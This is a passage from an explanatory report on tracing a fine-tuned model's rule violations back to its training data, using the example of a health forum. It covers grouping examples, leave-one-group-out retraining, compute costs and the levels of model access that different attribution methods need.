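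A group's name doesn't always explain its score either. The group that most strongly supported social reasoning contained documents that automatic classifiers had labeled as literature in a customer-support format. The forum would do better with groups that its members can act on. Grouping the examples by five sources (the volunteers and four chatbot instructions) and four topics would give 20 groups, averaging 200 examples each.

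The developer should form the groups before scoring anything. Heo and colleagues point out that examples interact, so the highest-scoring individual examples may not form the most influential group.

With so few groups, she could also skip the scores and measure each group's effect directly, by training one model on all the data and then one more for each group with that group left out. *GUDA* (2026), which covers image generators, says this takes too much compute when every model is trained from scratch, and approximates it by unlearning instead. For 20 groups, the forum would need 21 LoRA adapters, or 105 with five seeds for each. That may be feasible, though with 1,000 answers per adapter, a judge model would have to read most of them.

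If leaving out each group in turn makes no difference, the behavior may come from the base model or from signals all the groups share. The developer can then train on one group at a time, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems. If the violation appears whichever group she uses, she probably needs to add new examples rather than keep searching.

### What tracing costs

Ranking examples is fairly cheap. Xiao and Aranguri's rankings of the OLMo 2 pairs cost between $30 and $500. The cheapest, which used activation differences, took 12 hours on an H100, a data-center processor that rents for about $2.50 an hour. They also ran this method on a consumer graphics card in 36 hours, for about $10.

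Retraining took most of Rosser and Lee's time and money, even though they trained only small adapters. Every change they tested required another full round of DPO, and their published comparisons include 40 such rounds. The slow feedback was one of their main difficulties. The need to retrain is partly why they studied one behavior thoroughly instead of several briefly.

The compute needed can also depend on how many behaviors someone wants to trace. Most of the work in EK-FAC goes into estimating the curvature. Rosser and Lee took about two hours on eight processors to estimate the curvature and score the examples. The curvature estimate doesn't depend on the behavior, so the forum could reuse it for all its rules. A judge model has to process the whole dataset again for each new rule, unless the developer asks about several at once.

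Tracing pretraining data takes far more compute. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 processor hours, which would cost more than $90,000 at $2.50 an hour.

### What the forum needs access to

The forum has its own 4,000 examples, but it may not have the model's weights. Companies that host models often don't share them, and without them the developer can't compute gradients or activations. The table shows what each additional kind of access makes possible.

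| Access | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| The forum's training examples | Search their wording, compare embeddings, use a judge model |
| A service that fine-tunes a hosted model and returns only its answers | Compare it with the base model, run retraining tests |
| Weights of the base model and the fine-tuned one | Activation differences, gradient similarity, influence functions |
| Copies of the model saved during training | TracIn, LESS, SOURCE |
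| Full control of the training code | MAGIC |
| The base model's own training data | Trace behaviors that were there before fine-tuning |

The second row is more useful than it looks, because a judge model did best on the planted faults without using any weights, and a retraining test requires only retraining the model and reading its answers. The main risk is that the company replaces the base model between runs, and the violation rate changes for reasons unrelated to the forum's data.

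The item in the last row is the hardest to get. Matlin and colleagues stress that open weights are not the same as open data, and that a model released with only its weights is unsuitable for tracing pretraining documents. They list OLMo, Pythia and the models trained on the Common Pile among those that meet their requirements. A forum that starts from one of these could, in principle, trace where the base model learned to suggest doses. It would probably find that thousands of ordinary health pages contributed. The forum can't edit those pages, so its volunteers would still have to write the missing examples.
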